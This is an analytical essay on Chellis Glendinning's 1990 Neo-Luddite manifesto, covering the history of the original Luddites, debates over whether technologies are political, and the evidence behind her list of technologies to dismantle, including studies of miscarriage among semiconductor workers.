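# Chellis Glendinning's "Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto" (1990)

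## Who wrote the manifesto, and why did it invoke the Luddites?

"Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto" is a four-page essay by the American psychologist Chellis Glendinning. The *Utne Reader*, a magazine that draws on the US alternative press, published it in issue 38 (March/April 1990). The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines, mostly between 1811 and 1813, to defend their trades and communities. By 1990 "Luddite" was an insult for anyone afraid of machines. Glendinning reclaimed the word, using "Neo-Luddites" for people of her own time who doubted that unbridled technology amounts to progress.

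*Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto* (1990), available online at The Anarchist Library, opens with a short history of the Luddites and a list of recent protests in which Glendinning sees the same concerns. She then defines technology to include machines, the techniques for operating them and the social organizations that make them workable. She sets out three principles: neo-Luddites do not oppose technology as such, all technologies are political, and judging a technology by what it does for oneself is "dangerously limited". The essay ends with a four-point program. In the first point, Glendinning calls for dismantling nuclear, chemical, genetic engineering, television, electromagnetic and computer technologies. The other three points describe the technologies and the outlook she wants instead. Her last line, "We have a world to gain", comes from the *Communist Manifesto*.

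### Glendinning's route to the essay

Glendinning is the great-granddaughter of the founder of the Cleveland Clinic, but her experience as a patient led her to distrust medicine. In *I am a Luddite*, the opening chapter of an online book she wrote for the bicentenary of the Luddite revolt, she recalls that two years on the contraceptive pill gave her chronic infections. In 1970 she heard that a doctor had told Congress the pill was the largest experiment of its kind in the history of medicine. She switched to the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device worn in the uterus, and developed pelvic inflammatory disease.

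Glendinning's ideas about technology came mostly from two writers. A Berkeley course on the history of the city introduced her to Lewis Mumford, the historian and critic of machine civilization, and in the late 1970s she got to know Jerry Mander, who had written a book calling for the abolition of television. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, she followed the news from San Francisco in a state close to panic and decided that people needed to face such fears in groups. That June, at a conference on women's mental health, she led 150 women through an "Environmental Ritual". They stood in concentric circles, one for information, one for fear and rage and one for sorrow, and spoke aloud about what bombs and pollution had done to them. One woman blamed a miscarriage on pollution, and another's mother had died after working on the atomic tests in Nevada.

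Glendinning came to rely on such testimony as her method. In 1984, at the first congress of the National Association of Radiation Survivors, she met Andy Hawkinson, a former military policeman. In 1957 the US Army had posted him to Eniwetok Atoll, a nuclear test site in the Marshall Islands, without warning him of any danger. He learned of the danger twenty years later, after a magazine ran a story about two other Eniwetok veterans with the same ailments. His story sounded to Glendinning much like what had happened to her and other women with contraceptives. She began to speak of "technology survivors", people made ill by exposure to a harmful technology, and interviewed atomic veterans, asbestos workers, electronics workers and residents of Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State built beside a chemical dump. Forty-six survivors appear in her book *When Technology Wounds*, which came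 out on April 19, 1990, a few weeks after the manifesto.

In a chapter available from The Anarchist Library as *The Neo-Luddites*, Kirkpatrick Sale, a fellow critic of technology, traces the manifesto directly to those interviews. He writes that the survivors had come to see their injuries as symptoms of "a whole system gone awry", and that this made Glendinning think of the Luddites.

Glendinning's interviews for *When Technology Wounds* are good evidence of how an injury feels and how it affects a person's trust, because the people interviewed know these things firsthand. Hawkinson told her that he would have given up his mother, his wife and his children before his country, and that he could not cope with a government that did not return the loyalty. The interviews are weaker evidence of what caused an injury. Ricardo Candelaria, a Marine who was ordered to watch a Nevada bomb test from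 a foxhole a few miles away, learned in 1956 that he was sterile. Radiation may be the reason, but some men who never went near a bomb are sterile too, and telling the cases apart would require radiation doses and a comparison with similar men who stayed at home. The evidence of cause is weaker still in other cases. Publishers Weekly's favorable review of the book says the products "allegedly" caused the illnesses, and one of the 46 people interviewed is a dieter who blamed an artificial sweetener for her dizziness and anxiety.

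According to Kirkus Reviews (1990), the 46 people interviewed were "emblematic of healing processes" that Glendinning sets out in the second half of the book. Interviews with people chosen for how they coped can't show how many others fell ill either.

### The workers of 1811–1813

Glendinning names two machines that the Luddites attacked, the gig mill and the shearing frame, both used in Yorkshire's woolen trade. Woven wool has a fuzzy surface, called the nap, which cloth dressers known as croppers trimmed smooth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds (Binfield, 2004, *Writings of the Luddites*). The gig mill, which had been illegal since the sixteenth century, raised the nap to make it easier to cut. The shearing frame cut the nap with a less skilled operator, but gave a poorer finish than a good cropper could.

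The Luddite revolt began among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who made stockings on frames that their trade had used for two centuries. They accepted the frame itself, but objected to employers who used extra-wide frames to knit sheets of material, then cut it up and sewed it into shoddy stockings. They also objected to the hiring of "colts", workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required.

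Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* describes how knitters in the village of Arnold began, early in 1811, by removing the jack-wires that frames need to run and leaving them in local churches, without breaking anything. They offered to return the wires if employers paid fair prices for work, hired apprenticed men, gave up the cheap cut-up stockings and paid in cash rather than goods. The employers refused, and on the night of March 11 the knitters destroyed about sixty frames. That November, a band broke into a hosier's house at Bulwell and smashed all the wide frames but left the standard ones alone. Luddites later destroyed some standard frames too, where the owner had cut wages or put women to work on them.

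Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, argues that the knitters had practical reasons to break frames in a dispute over pay and hiring. They worked in scattered cottages and villages, had no strike funds and mostly rented their frames from the employers they were fighting. A strike was hard to organize and easy to undercut, but nobody could work a broken frame. Hobsbawm calls the technique "collective bargaining by riot", and workers had used it against mine gear, raw wool and haystacks for a century before the Luddites, who took their name from an imaginary general, Ned Ludd.

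### A clash of worldviews?

Glendinning writes that most students of European history dismiss the Luddites as "reckless machine-smashers". That complaint was fair in 1950, but by 1990 Hobsbawm and others had been contesting the picture for decades. She traces the revolt to "a clash between two worldviews": laissez-faire capitalism, which concentrated wealth and power and justified this as progress, and an older, decentralized way of life that joined work, community and family through craft guilds, village networks and townships.

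The first half of this is well supported. E. P. Thompson placed the Luddite movement in a crisis that came as paternalism, under which the law protected trades, gave way to laissez-faire. His 1963 chapter on the Luddites appears in French as Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Une armée de justiciers*. Griffin notes that Parliament repealed the ban on unapprenticed labor in the woolen trades in 1809, and that the workers' mass petitions, one with a reported 130,000 signatures, failed.

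The older worldview is harder to find in the record. Textile workers petitioned Parliament, quoted statutes and wanted the state to enforce them across a whole trade, so "decentralized" describes where many of them lived better than what they asked for. Not all of them had a settled community to defend. According to BSLS's *Binfield, Kevin (ed), Writings of the Luddites* (2017), a review of Binfield's collection, Midlands Luddites did, but the weavers around Manchester had no established identity and were trying to create one. Defending a trade also meant keeping people out of it, including women. Glendinning leaves this out, although she likens Neo-Luddites to the movements that challenged traditional gender roles.

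Binfield goes further and denies that machinery was the main cause. War had closed foreign markets, food prices were very high, and machines were simply the targets within reach. As evidence, Binfield notes that the attacks stopped after the government lifted its trade restrictions, food became cheaper, and some employers made concessions, even though the machines stayed. This is suggestive, but the government had also sent in spies and, by Hobsbawm's figure, 12,000 troops, and had hanged a number of Luddites. The end of the attacks therefore doesn't show how much the Luddites hated the machines.

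Binfield's account of what the Luddites wanted seems too narrow. In an interview excerpted in The Dish's *The Luddite Myth* (2011), Binfield says they wanted machines to make good products and to be run by apprenticed workers on decent pay: "Those were their only concerns." Hobsbawm agrees that the worker cared little about "technical progress in the abstract", but argues that the worker was protecting a customary standard of life, which included freedom and dignity as well as wages, and objected most deeply to the change in relations between employers and workers. Glendinning similarly writes that the machines threatened the quality of the Luddites' lives and the structure of their communities. She differs from Hobsbawm only in treating these grievances as one side of a contest between philosophies.

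The literary scholar Steven E. Jones thinks modern admirers of the Luddites generally go wrong at this step. In *Against Technology* (2006), he writes that they are "constructing the very philosophy they claim to discover". The Luddites left threatening letters and ballads, but hardly any philosophical statements. They spoke of "machinery", and the idea of technology as a single force with a will of its own came much later. Jones points out that the Luddites were also technologists, skilled operators of complicated equipment who fought for their right to it.

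Randall (1986), however, in *The philosophy of Luddism*, applied the word "philosophy" to the woolen workers of the West of England in the two decades before the revolt. Griffin credits Randall with rebutting the idea that machine breakers had no considered thoughts about machinery. Still, a cropper could have a well-developed view of custom, fair dealing and trade law without having any view of technology in general.

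Jones had warned that readers worried about ecology tend to turn the Luddites into defenders of nature, and Glendinning's later revision of her own text illustrates this. In 1990 she wrote that the Luddites' worldview joined "work, community, and family". In *technology is political*, her adaptation for the bicentenary, it joins "work, community, family, and nature", and "local sustainability" replaces the townships. She offers no new evidence about the Luddites for either change.

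Jones is less reliable on Glendinning. He quotes her as predicting a "leaderless movement of passive resistance to consumerism" and bases part of his contrast between old and new Luddites on those words, but they do not appear in the 1990 essay. He also borrows Edward Tenner's quip that the indignation of nineteenth-century producers has become the irritation of late-twentieth-century consumers. This may describe a professor who hates e-mail, but not an asbestos worker with lung cancer, whose complaint is a serious injury suffered at work.

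### What the old and new Luddites share

A defender of the manifesto can answer that Glendinning's comparison doesn't require the Luddites to have been philosophers. Where she compares the two groups directly, she says that "we too" are desperate people protecting livelihoods, communities and families. Most of what historians have found doesn't contradict this claim about shared concerns. The economist Charles Cobb, whom Sale quotes, concedes that the original Luddites "focused on the particular effects of particular machines", while Neo-Luddites worry about how dependence on technology changes the character of a whole society, and do not expect to fix that by smashing things. Sale accepts the distinction but softens it, arguing that the Luddites also felt their society changing, perhaps more keenly because they had seen two decades of industrialism rather than two centuries and knew the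 old ways at first hand.

I find Cobb's version stronger, and Glendinning could accept it while giving up little except her sentence about worldviews. She can keep the Luddites as a precedent for people who refused to treat novelty and profit as sufficient reasons to accept a machine. She also had a reason to use their name. She later wrote that the winners of the earlier conflict had made "Luddite" a dirty word, and as long as it stayed one, people could use it to dismiss anyone who criticized a technology.

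Who, then, counts as a Neo-Luddite? Glendinning's definition takes in activists, workers, neighbors, social critics and scholars who question the modern worldview in which "unbridled technology represents progress". So membership is a matter of belief. Her examples, however, are all acts:

- Students at Berkeley kicked and smashed television sets as "therapy for the victims of technology".
- At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, a businesswoman from Los Angeles took a crowbar and other tools to a military computer. Sale dates this to 1987 and describes the machine as part of a missile system.
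- Villagers in India wrapped themselves around trees to stop bulldozers from clearing their forests.
- People living near Narita airport in Japan sat on the tarmac to block the planes.
- West Germans climbed factory smokestacks to protest the emissions behind acid rain, which was killing the Black Forest.

Only the first two broke any machines. The Berkeley students were the most theatrical and had the least at stake in their livelihoods. The Indian villagers broke nothing, but they come closest to the knitters of Arnold because they were defending the place where they lived and made their living. They may have wanted to keep their forest without rejecting the modern idea of progress. Someone can oppose a runway without holding a general view of aviation, and a smokestack protester might be content with a filter. Glendinning gives no statement of belief from any of these people beyond the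 students' remark about therapy. She infers their worldview from their protests, as she does with the Luddites.

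## What does it mean to say that all technologies are political?

Glendinning thinks that machines express worldviews, which is why she also infers a worldview from a protest. In the text at The Anarchist Library, she credits her broad definition of technology to Mumford and adds that a technology "reflects a worldview", meaning a society's picture of life, death, human potential and people's relation to one another and to nature. She says modern society's worldview favors rational thinking, efficiency and scientific detachment, and makes humans the owners of nature. Its products, she says, include nuclear power plants, laser beams and satellites.

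Of her three principles, Glendinning's argument depends most on the claim that all technologies are political, because it is meant to explain why she wants to dismantle whole classes of technology instead of giving better people control of them.

### Harm and origin

The manifesto's first principle is that Neo-Luddites "are not anti-technology". Glendinning calls technology "intrinsic to human creativity and culture" and opposes only some kinds. She opposes technologies that are "at root, destructive of human lives and communities". She also rejects those that come from a worldview in which people realize their potential through reason, find fulfillment by acquiring things and improve society by developing technology. Her program still keeps a place for reason beside creative and spiritual life.

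These tests can give different results. Glendinning recommends solar power, so she presumably thinks it passes the harm test. But Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the largest American telephone company, produced the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and satellites were among its first uses. The cell seems like a very typical product of the worldview she rejects. Indoor cooking fires fail the harm test because their smoke damages people's lungs, yet Glendinning has no objection to the worldview of many of the people who use them.

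As written, the origin test is a poor one because it is based on where a thing came from. An antibiotic made for profit still cures pneumonia. Glendinning could treat origin as a warning sign, since people who care only about efficiency will probably leave other things out of their designs. That is sensible, but someone would then have to check the design, and the judgment would depend on the harm test. Alternatively, she could mean that the worldview stays in the machine and leads its users to live by it. This would be a claim about the machine itself, and she needs her argument against neutrality to support it.

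### The argument against neutrality

The neutrality thesis is the view that technologies are tools whose good or harm depends only on who uses them and how. Glendinning's case against it has four steps:

1. A technology consists of machines, techniques and social organizations (from Mumford).
2. A society's worldview determines which of these it produces.
3. Technologies are structured to serve particular powerful interests (from Mander).
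4. So the technologies of mass technological society help to perpetuate that society, and neither better users nor rules about individual products will put them right.

The broad definition of technology in step 1 makes the neutrality thesis very easy to refute. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, suspects that philosophers discuss single objects such as bridges and hammers partly because neutrality is much harder to defend once "technology" includes the people who build and run things. People have values, so a technology with people in it has values. But the broad definition also makes step 4 harder to defend. If the organization is part of the technology, changing the organization changes the technology, and reform looks more promising than Glendinning allows. A nuclear plant with a strict, independent regulator would be a different technology from the same plant without one.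 To rule out reform, she has to show that the machine determines how the organization works.

The move from worldviews to interests is also loose. A whole society can share a worldview, including the people who do badly under it, whereas interests belong to particular groups. A factory's owner and its workers may both believe in efficiency but want opposite things from a new machine.

Calling a technology "political" is not by itself a criticism. If all technologies are political, so are the community solar and wind systems that Glendinning recommends. She seems happy for them to be political, since she asks for technologies in which politics and ecology are "merged for the benefit of life on Earth".

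The argument runs together three claims that need different evidence:

- **Designers' interests shape a technology.** To show this, a historian has to find out what the designers wanted and what else they could have built. The remedy is a better design.
- **Some technologies require certain social arrangements.** This needs evidence that nobody could run the technology any other way. If so, people must either accept the arrangements or do without the technology.
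- **Some effects follow whoever uses the technology.** This calls for a comparison between different users, and leaves open whether a redesign would help.

Glendinning attributes to Mander the view that technologies are "consciously structured" to serve the powerful, a claim about their designers. But in *Four Arguments for the Elimination of Television*, Mander (1978) argues against the idea that technology is neutral mostly by pointing to what technologies require. He writes that anyone who accepts an army also accepts generals, and will get people who like fighting and are good at it. Anyone who accepts cars also accepts roads, oil and huge institutions to find the oil. Nuclear power brings a technical and military elite with it, because a few friends could not build a plant or look after its waste for thousands of years.

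Mander's argument needs a strong link between each technology and its political consequences, though nobody has to have planned them. Some of these links are much stronger than others. Cars need roads, but Amsterdam and Houston both have cars and their streets are very different.

### Television and the Dalkon Shield

Glendinning illustrates the principle with two examples. Television, she writes, "does not just bring entertainment and information" but also gives corporations a "surefire method" of expanding their markets and controlling social and political thought. The Dalkon Shield, the contraceptive that had injured her, made birth control easier but also made "tremendous profits" at a time when the largest generation in American history was coming of age and the pill was out of favor. In both cases she puts the harm to users in parentheses: weaker family communication and shorter attention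 spans from television, and septic abortions, sterility and death from the Shield. Her main point is about who gained. But profit is weak evidence that a technology is political, since the makers of bicycles and hearing aids profit too.

Mander has better evidence about television. In 1972 he was closing his advertising agency when traditional Hopi elders needed help fighting a strip mine at Black Mesa, Arizona. A network crew that clearly sympathized with the elders produced a four-minute report for the evening news. Viewers saw cranes, officials in suits talking about jobs, and old people in the desert talking about the Great Spirit. A power company's commercial about the need to tap all energy resources followed. Mander thought the elders came across as tragic and a little silly. He decided that he couldn't have done better in four minutes, though he could have sold a car in one.

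This example shows that good intentions were not enough, but it doesn't show that television itself was the cause. The network chose the four minutes, the balance of interviews and the commercial break. A filmmaker with two hours and no sponsor would have faced different limits. Mander anticipates this objection by arguing that people in darkened living rooms cannot feel the wind or the land. But readers of his chapter can't feel them either, and he evidently thinks he can get something across in writing.

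Mander also argues that television was bound to end up under the control of "the present powers-that-be". Broadcasting from a few expensive stations to millions of sets did favor large institutions, but not corporations in particular. Britain's BBC ran television without commercials, and there were no corporations behind Soviet television. Mander (1993), in *In the Absence of the Sacred*, names governments and the military alongside corporations, which makes his claim more plausible than Glendinning's. Cheap cameras and online video have since let almost anyone reach an audience, although a few companies own the biggest sites.

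The Dalkon Shield is a weaker example. Its particular danger came from its tail string, a sheathed bundle of fibers that could draw bacteria up into the uterus. Most other intrauterine devices had a single-strand string, and such devices are still among the world's most widely used contraceptives. Until 1976, two years after the Shield left the American market, US law did not generally require makers of medical devices to show that their products were safe before selling them. The Shield looks like a defective product that regulators had too little power to stop. A different string would have removed much of the danger, and an earlier law might have kept the Shield off the market.

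Glendinning could answer that the Dalkon Shield was political because a company put profit ahead of women's health and the state let it. Her definition of technology includes the company. But if so, Congress changed the technology in 1976 by ordinary regulation, which she says is not enough. The Shield supports the claim that commercial interests shape products, but it gives no reason to think that intrauterine devices require a particular kind of politics, or that they would do the same harm whoever made them.

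### Low bridges, tomatoes and the atom bomb

The political scientist Langdon Winner had already separated some of these claims in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). He uses "politics" to mean "arrangements of power and authority in human associations", and describes two ways in which technologies can be political.

Sometimes a flexible design settles a dispute in favor of one group. Winner's example is the road bridges of Long Island, some of which have as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb. He says Robert Moses, New York's master builder, had about two hundred of them built low to stop twelve-foot buses from carrying poor and Black people to Jones Beach.

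Another example is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed. It cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large growers could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and mechanization had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s. Nobody planned this, but Winner thinks that decades of research aimed at large farms had biased the outcome in their favor. The harvester is a better example for Glendinning than either of her own, because it shows a technology shifting power without anyone "consciously" structuring it to do so.

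Winner argues that other technologies are inherently political. An atom bomb needs a rigid chain of command whether a democracy or a dictatorship owns it. He quotes Mander's remark about nuclear power and its elite as an example of this kind of argument, and largely agrees with it. If reactors ran on recycled plutonium, for example, the risk of theft would create pressure for background checks, wiretaps and informers. He distinguishes technologies that require a particular political arrangement from those that only suit one, as supporters of solar power believe solar energy suits democracy. He doubts that renewable energy is democratic by nature, and expects its effects to depend on the hardware and institutions people choose.

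Only the choice of whether to adopt an inherently political technology matters, while the design of a flexible one matters too. Winner notes that adding electronic sorters to the harvester changed its effect on the balance of wealth and power. Glendinning's call to dismantle the technologies on her list depends on their being more like the bomb than the harvester, but she doesn't argue that they are.

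Later scrutiny has weakened the bridge example. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traces the story to two conversations in Robert Caro's biography of Moses, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a planner who had measured overpasses with a yardstick and drawn his own conclusion. Parkways across the United States barred buses and trucks anyway, so Moses could hardly have let buses onto his. Ordinary roads also led to the beaches. Moses did veto a railway branch to Jones Beach, but Joerges doubts that this proves prejudice.

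This seriously weakens the claim that the bridges were built to serve one man's racism. It weakens less the claim that the parkways favored people with cars, because a ban on buses has much the same effect as a low bridge, and the low bridge makes the ban harder to lift. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) still use the example, discussing it through Hannah Arendt's political philosophy before turning to social media algorithms.

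Heyndels points out that Winner's philosophical argument holds even if the story is false. If the neutrality thesis is that an artifact *cannot* embody a value, one possible counterexample is enough to refute it. This helps Winner but not Glendinning, whose claim is about all the technologies people have actually built.

### Looking for the values in a bridge

Pitt's *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill* (2014) gives the fullest recent defense of the view that technology is neutral. According to Miller's reconstruction in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), Pitt argues that an artifact can meaningfully contain values only if people can observe them in it, and that they can't. A blueprint for an overpass gives its height and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing in the drawing shows that one number reflects prejudice and the other engineering. Pitt asks of the values supposedly in the finished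 bridge, "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?" He grants that engineers weigh cost against safety, but he thinks it trivial to call technology value-laden on those grounds, because anyone who makes a decision does the same.

Miller replies with the example of city benches that have high bars between the seats to stop homeless people from lying down. Miller says that when a feature serves a value-laden purpose and has no other reasonable justification, the object embodies the value. This matters because objects outlast their makers' opinions. The designers of the New York subway could have made it accessible to people with disabilities, but doing so now would mean digging much of it up.

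Heyndels thinks Pitt is wrong to treat an artifact as a mere physical object. Unlike a rock, a hammer has a function, so it can be a bad hammer. Historians and sociologists routinely find out what things are for. Heyndels cites the argument over Moses as an example, and it is a good one, because Joerges could not have checked what values had gone into a bridge if nobody could find that out.

Harm can also occur without intent. In 2009 users found that a Hewlett-Packard camera followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's. In *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, Klenk (2021) looks at which actions an artifact makes more likely in given circumstances rather than at designers' intentions, partly because outsiders often can't know those intentions. This account would suit Glendinning better than her claim that technologies are "consciously structured", because researchers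 wouldn't have to guess at anyone's motives to test, for instance, whether television makes families talk less. But what a technology makes more likely can change with the circumstances, so the account gives her no general reason to give up on reform.

Pitt seems wrong that artifacts never embody values in any interesting sense. His worry that blaming machines excuses the people responsible is stronger. Miller answers that weapons companies also avoid blame by treating technology as neutral, when they claim merely to supply tools. Glendinning, at least, blames the corporations as well as their products.

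### The word processor

The third principle, that the personal view of technology is "dangerously limited", is about evidence. Glendinning's example is a person who says, "but I couldn't live without my word processor". Without denying that the machine is useful, she objects that the remark leaves out the workers contaminated by toxic chemicals in electronics plants and the corporations that gain power through exclusive access to databases. The strength of the evidence for these harms is a separate matter. She wants people to ask "not just what is gained — but what is lost, and by whom", and to count other species and natural systems among the losers.

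This is the most useful of the three principles, and it would hold even if technologies were neutral. A satisfied user knows a technology's benefits well but may know nothing about its harms. Advertising makes this worse. Glendinning, following Mander, notes that sellers introduced pesticides as a way to feed the hungry and nuclear energy as "too cheap to meter".

Contamination and corporate power are different kinds of loss, though. A factory might stop poisoning its workers by changing its solvents or ventilation, and the word processor would work as before. The database problem is harder to fix because it concerns relative power. In his later book, Mander writes that people edit their copy on personal computers and believe this makes them more powerful, while banks, armies and multinational corporations gain far more from the same technology. If he is right, every user could benefit from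 a computer and still lose power relative to large institutions, and asking users whether they like their computers would not reveal that loss.

Mumford thought that personal benefits help the system keep its hold. The Frailest Thing's *The Magnificent Bribe* (2018) quotes his 1964 essay on authoritarian and democratic technics, in which he asks why his age surrendered so easily to an authoritarian technology. He answers that the system offers everyone a share in its goods, a bargain he calls a "magnificent bribe". The word "bribe" implies that people are giving up something they ought to keep, but somebody who has weighed the losses and still wants the word processor has simply made a choice.

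One person's refusal also achieves very little. A writer who goes back to a typewriter does not clean up any factories or open any databases. A post from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) describes the philosopher David Morrow's argument that technologies make some options easier and others harder, which can create collective action problems, where each person does what is best for them and everyone ends up worse off. Sensible purchases can therefore add up to a bad result, which is why Glendinning is right to look beyond individual buyers.

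The principle also applies to Glendinning's own evidence, because a technology survivor's story is itself a personal view of technology. It can reveal a loss that happy users missed, and who bore it, but it can't show how large that loss is compared with the gains. The question "by whom?" has to cover the gains too, including those of people who never bought the machine.

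## Which technologies did it want dismantled, and do its reasons hold up?

The first point of Glendinning's program is where she is most specific about what would be given up. In just over a hundred words in The Anarchist Library's text, she names six classes of technology that Neo-Luddites want dismantled and gives reasons for each. She offers no evidence there for any of those reasons.

| Class | Reason in the manifesto | Kind of claim | What the evidence shows |
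|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | "disease and death at every stage of the fuel cycle" | Medical | Strong for uranium mining and the Chernobyl accident, weak for stored fuel from power plants |
| Chemical | Synthetic, often poisonous chemicals change natural processes and leave toxic waste that nobody can dispose of | Ecological, medical | True of some chemicals but not of the whole class |
| Genetic engineering | "dangerous mutagens" bring "unprecedented risks" once released | Ecological | No sign that engineered crops are less safe to eat; resistant weeds are a real problem |
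| Television | Controls minds from the center, disrupts community life and poisons the environment | Political, ecological | Modest effects on votes and community life; old sets contained lead |
| Electromagnetic | Radiation alters the natural electricity of living beings, causing stress and disease | Medical | No link between mobile phones and brain cancer in people, but tumors in male rats |
| Computer | Disease and death in manufacture and use, more centralized political power, less direct experience of life | Medical, political | More miscarriages among chip workers of the 1980s; leukemia uncertain; the rest mixed |

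An archived version of Wikipedia's article *Neo-Luddism* lists only four of Glendinning's six classes. It omits television, puts computers under electromagnetic technologies, and adds examples she never mentions, including refrigeration, medicine, smoke detection and insulin. Later versions drop the examples but still leave out television and computers. The added examples wrongly suggest that she set out to take insulin away from diabetics. But her wording exempts neither radiotherapy nor the genetically engineered bacteria that had been making insulin for patients since 1982. In most of the six classes, her reason applies to some of the technologies, but she condemns all of them.

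### Radiation, chemicals and altered genes

The manifesto's charge against nuclear technologies is strongest at the first stage of the fuel cycle, uranium mining. Radon in the mines gave many miners lung cancer, including Navajo men in the American Southwest. Most of the proven harm from reactors comes from the 1986 Chernobyl explosion. It killed 28 plant workers and firefighters through radiation sickness within months, and later caused thousands of thyroid cancers in people who had drunk contaminated milk as children. UNSCEAR, the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, has found no illness among residents near Fukushima that it can attribute to radiation from the 2011 accident there. Spent fuel from power plants has caused little or no known disease so far, though it will stay dangerous for thousands of years.

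So "every stage" is too strong. The harm from nuclear power also has to be compared with the harm from its alternatives. Coal smoke has killed far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power has, even counting Chernobyl, so anyone who wants to dismantle reactors has to say what will replace them.

Glendinning is right that some synthetic chemicals last far longer than anyone intended. PFAS, compounds used in nonstick pans and firefighting foam, are found in almost everyone's blood, and in 2023 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed one of them as a cause of human cancer. But being synthetic doesn't make a substance poisonous or persistent, since aspirin is synthetic and arsenic occurs naturally.

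Glendinning says genetic engineering creates "mutagens", but she probably meant mutants. A mutagen is something that causes mutations, such as X-rays or tobacco smoke. She was writing four years before the first engineered food crop went on sale, so she could only guess at the effects. A 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences found no evidence that foods from engineered crops were less safe than others, though it did find that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a major problem for farmers. Her phrase "unprecedented risks" fits "mirror" bacteria better than it fits crops. These bacteria would be built from molecules that are mirror images of the natural ones, and in 2024 a group of leading biologists warned that they might evade the immune systems of most living things. The biologists asked scientists not to make such bacteria, but did not ask them to give up genetic engineering.

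Glendinning later wrote a pamphlet against electromagnetic radiation, and Wild Culture printed her list of actions against antennas and Wi-Fi beside an admiring review by her fellow Neo-Luddite Stephanie Mills. Most of the entries are protests, court orders and bans, which show that people were worried but not that they were ill. She also lists the 2011 decision by the WHO's cancer agency to classify radio-frequency fields as "a Class 2B carcinogen", a category that means only that the fields are possibly carcinogenic.

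A 2024 review commissioned by the WHO found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer in people, even after ten years or more of use. A 2025 review of animal studies, also commissioned by the WHO, found with high certainty that exposure increased tumors of the heart and brain in male rats. In the best-known rat experiment, though, researchers exposed the animals' whole bodies for about nine hours a day over two years, which is very different from holding a phone. The human evidence bears more directly on Glendinning's claim, but the rat results are a good reason for more research. As for stress, people who believe that the fields make them ill do have symptoms, but in blind trials they have generally had them whether or not the transmitter was on.

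Television influences politics, but "mind-controlling" overstates how much. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan estimated that the arrival of Fox News in American towns between 1996 and 2000 added less than one percentage point to the Republican vote there. Television may have done more harm to community life, since Benjamin Olken found that Indonesian villagers with better reception took part less in local groups. The concern about poison was also justified, because an old television's glass tube could contain several pounds of lead. Flat screens removed the lead without requiring people to give up television.

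### Minsky and the chemicals in computers

Glendinning made part of her case against computers in a 1990 radio debate with Marvin Minsky, the MIT professor who helped found the field of artificial intelligence. By her account, someone asked whether she had any objections to computers, and she named several deadly chemicals used to make them. She says Minsky replied, "It doesn't matter," after she also brought up Yolanda Lozano, a 36-year-old worker at the GTE plant in Albuquerque who had died of cancer. Glendinning attributed the cancer to chemicals on the job.

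No other record of the exchange has come to light. She writes that it took place on Public Radio International during her book tour, but her own footnote cites a Canadian Broadcasting program, "Neo-Luddism Is Sweeping North America", which National Public Radio rebroadcast on March 26, 1990, more than three weeks before the book came out. Such mix-ups are common and don't make the remark much less likely. The bigger problem is that she quotes only three words from Minsky, without their context. They don't show whether he was callously dismissing a worker's death or making the good objection that a factory could change its solvents and still make the same computer.

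Her list of chemicals gives that objection some support. It begins with chlorofluorocarbons, which electronics firms used to clean circuit boards and which destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to limit them in 1987, rich countries stopped making nearly all of them by 1996, and computer production kept growing.

But replacing a chemical can cause new harm. One electronics company in South Korea replaced its chlorofluorocarbons with solvents containing 2-bromopropane. In 1995, 16 of 25 women who had worked with the solvents were found to have stopped menstruating, according to *Reproductive Hazards Still Persist in the Microelectronics Industry* (Kim, Kim and Lim, 2015).

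### What happened to the chip workers

We can't tell from Lozano's death what the chemicals did, just as we couldn't tell from Candelaria's sterility what the bomb test did. Comparisons between groups of workers are more useful, and the best evidence that the chemicals caused harm concerns miscarriage.

*Semiconductor Work and the Risk of Spontaneous Abortion* (Kim, Sung and colleagues, 2019) pooled six mostly American studies of women who worked in the chip industry between 1980 and 1993. Women in fabrication, where workers etch circuits onto silicon wafers, had 1.29 times the miscarriage risk of other workers (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.57). If 15 of every 100 pregnancies among the other workers ended in miscarriage, about 19 would in fabrication. Women in photolithography, the step that uses light and solvents to print the circuit, had about 1.4 times the risk.

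These results have weaknesses. The four cohort studies, which compared groups of workers, gave a risk of 1.43, but the two case-control studies, which started from women who had miscarried, gave 0.86 and found no significant difference. All six were of middling quality, and one followed only 28% of the women it had screened. Researchers suspected glycol ethers, solvents used in photolithography that were already a concern in 1983. The cohort studies found a higher risk among women exposed to them, but the pooled result of all the studies was not statistically significant. The evidence still most likely reflects a moderate increase in miscarriages in the 1980s, while Glendinning was writing.

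The danger may have remained after the industry gave up glycol ethers. Kim, Kim and Lim used Korean health insurance claims from 2008 to 2012 to compare women at the country's three largest microelectronics firms, about 39,000 a year, with other women. Women in their twenties at these firms were treated for miscarriage 1.57 times as often as women outside the workforce and 1.37 times as often as bank workers. For women in their thirties, the difference from bank workers was small and could be due to chance.

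This seems to fit Glendinning's argument very well, since the miscarriages continued after the best-known hazard was gone. But the researchers had to count miscarriages per woman rather than per pregnancy, so a group in which more women became pregnant would show more miscarriages even if the risk per pregnancy were the same. Factory work in general may also explain some of the gap. Scimex's *Women working in health or social work* reports on an analysis of 1.8 million pregnant Korean women, which found a higher risk of early miscarriage in manufacturing jobs than in finance and insurance.

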